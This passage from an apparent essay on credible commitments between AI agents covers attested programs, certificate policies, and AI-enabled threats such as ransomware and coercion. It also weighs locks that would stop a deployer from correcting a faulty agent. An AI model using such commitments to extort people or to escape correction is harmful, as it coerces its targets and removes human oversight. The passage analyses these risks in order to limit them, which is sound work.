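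The stakes can be much higher than in a produce contract. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that ransomware becomes more effective if the attacker can credibly promise to restore the data after payment, and that AI-controlled weapons could make coercion more common. It adds that a commitment may be credible only to the extent that humans cannot intervene, which gives people a reason to hand over control.

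One reply is that threats are harder to prove than promises because the target has no reason to help. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* reviews ways AI systems might make commitments credible: designs that others can read, a far more capable arbitrator, networks of agents that vouch for one another, simple automatic devices, delegates with different incentives, and reputation and punishment. Several of these methods take work from both sides, which someone who hopes to gain from a trade will do, but the target of a threat can refuse to listen.

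Leskelä makes an exception for simple automatic devices, which work well for destructive threats but can't express complicated trade agreements. Attested programs are close to this exception. A customer's agent can check a signature in a fraction of a millisecond, and may do so automatically before anyone has decided whether it should. The reply would be stronger if agents accepted only certificates for an agreed list of plans and treated a supplier with any other certificate as if it had none. A supplier that expected its customers to keep to this policy would then gain nothing by certifying the odd-week plan.

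That policy of refusal is itself a commitment, since a customer facing a certified odd-week supplier would earn more by giving in. Competition makes refusing much easier, because a customer that can find a supplier certified as tit-for-tat earns 10.5 instead of 3.5. Self-serving certificates are therefore mainly a danger where the supplier has no rivals.

Operators of the certification system can also refuse to support harmful commitments. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that some contracts might need extra approval or disclosure before an Airlock will enforce them, and Leskelä suggests that a shared arbitrator could apply minimal rules against aggression. Someone could still build a private device, but a threat is less credible if the victim has to trust the extortionist's own equipment.

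Making commitments hard to reverse would have a drawback even if threats were banned. Attestation shows which agent is running now, but the deployer can replace it tomorrow unless something prevents that. A lock that lasts for the whole contract would reassure the customer, but it would also stop the supplier from correcting an agent that mistakes spoiled food for fraud. Automatic systems for nuclear retaliation carried the same risk on a far larger scale. Leskelä notes that unforeseen details such as unusual weather led to mistaken near-launches. For a ten-week produce contract, the deployer can limit the harm by locking the agent for that contract only.
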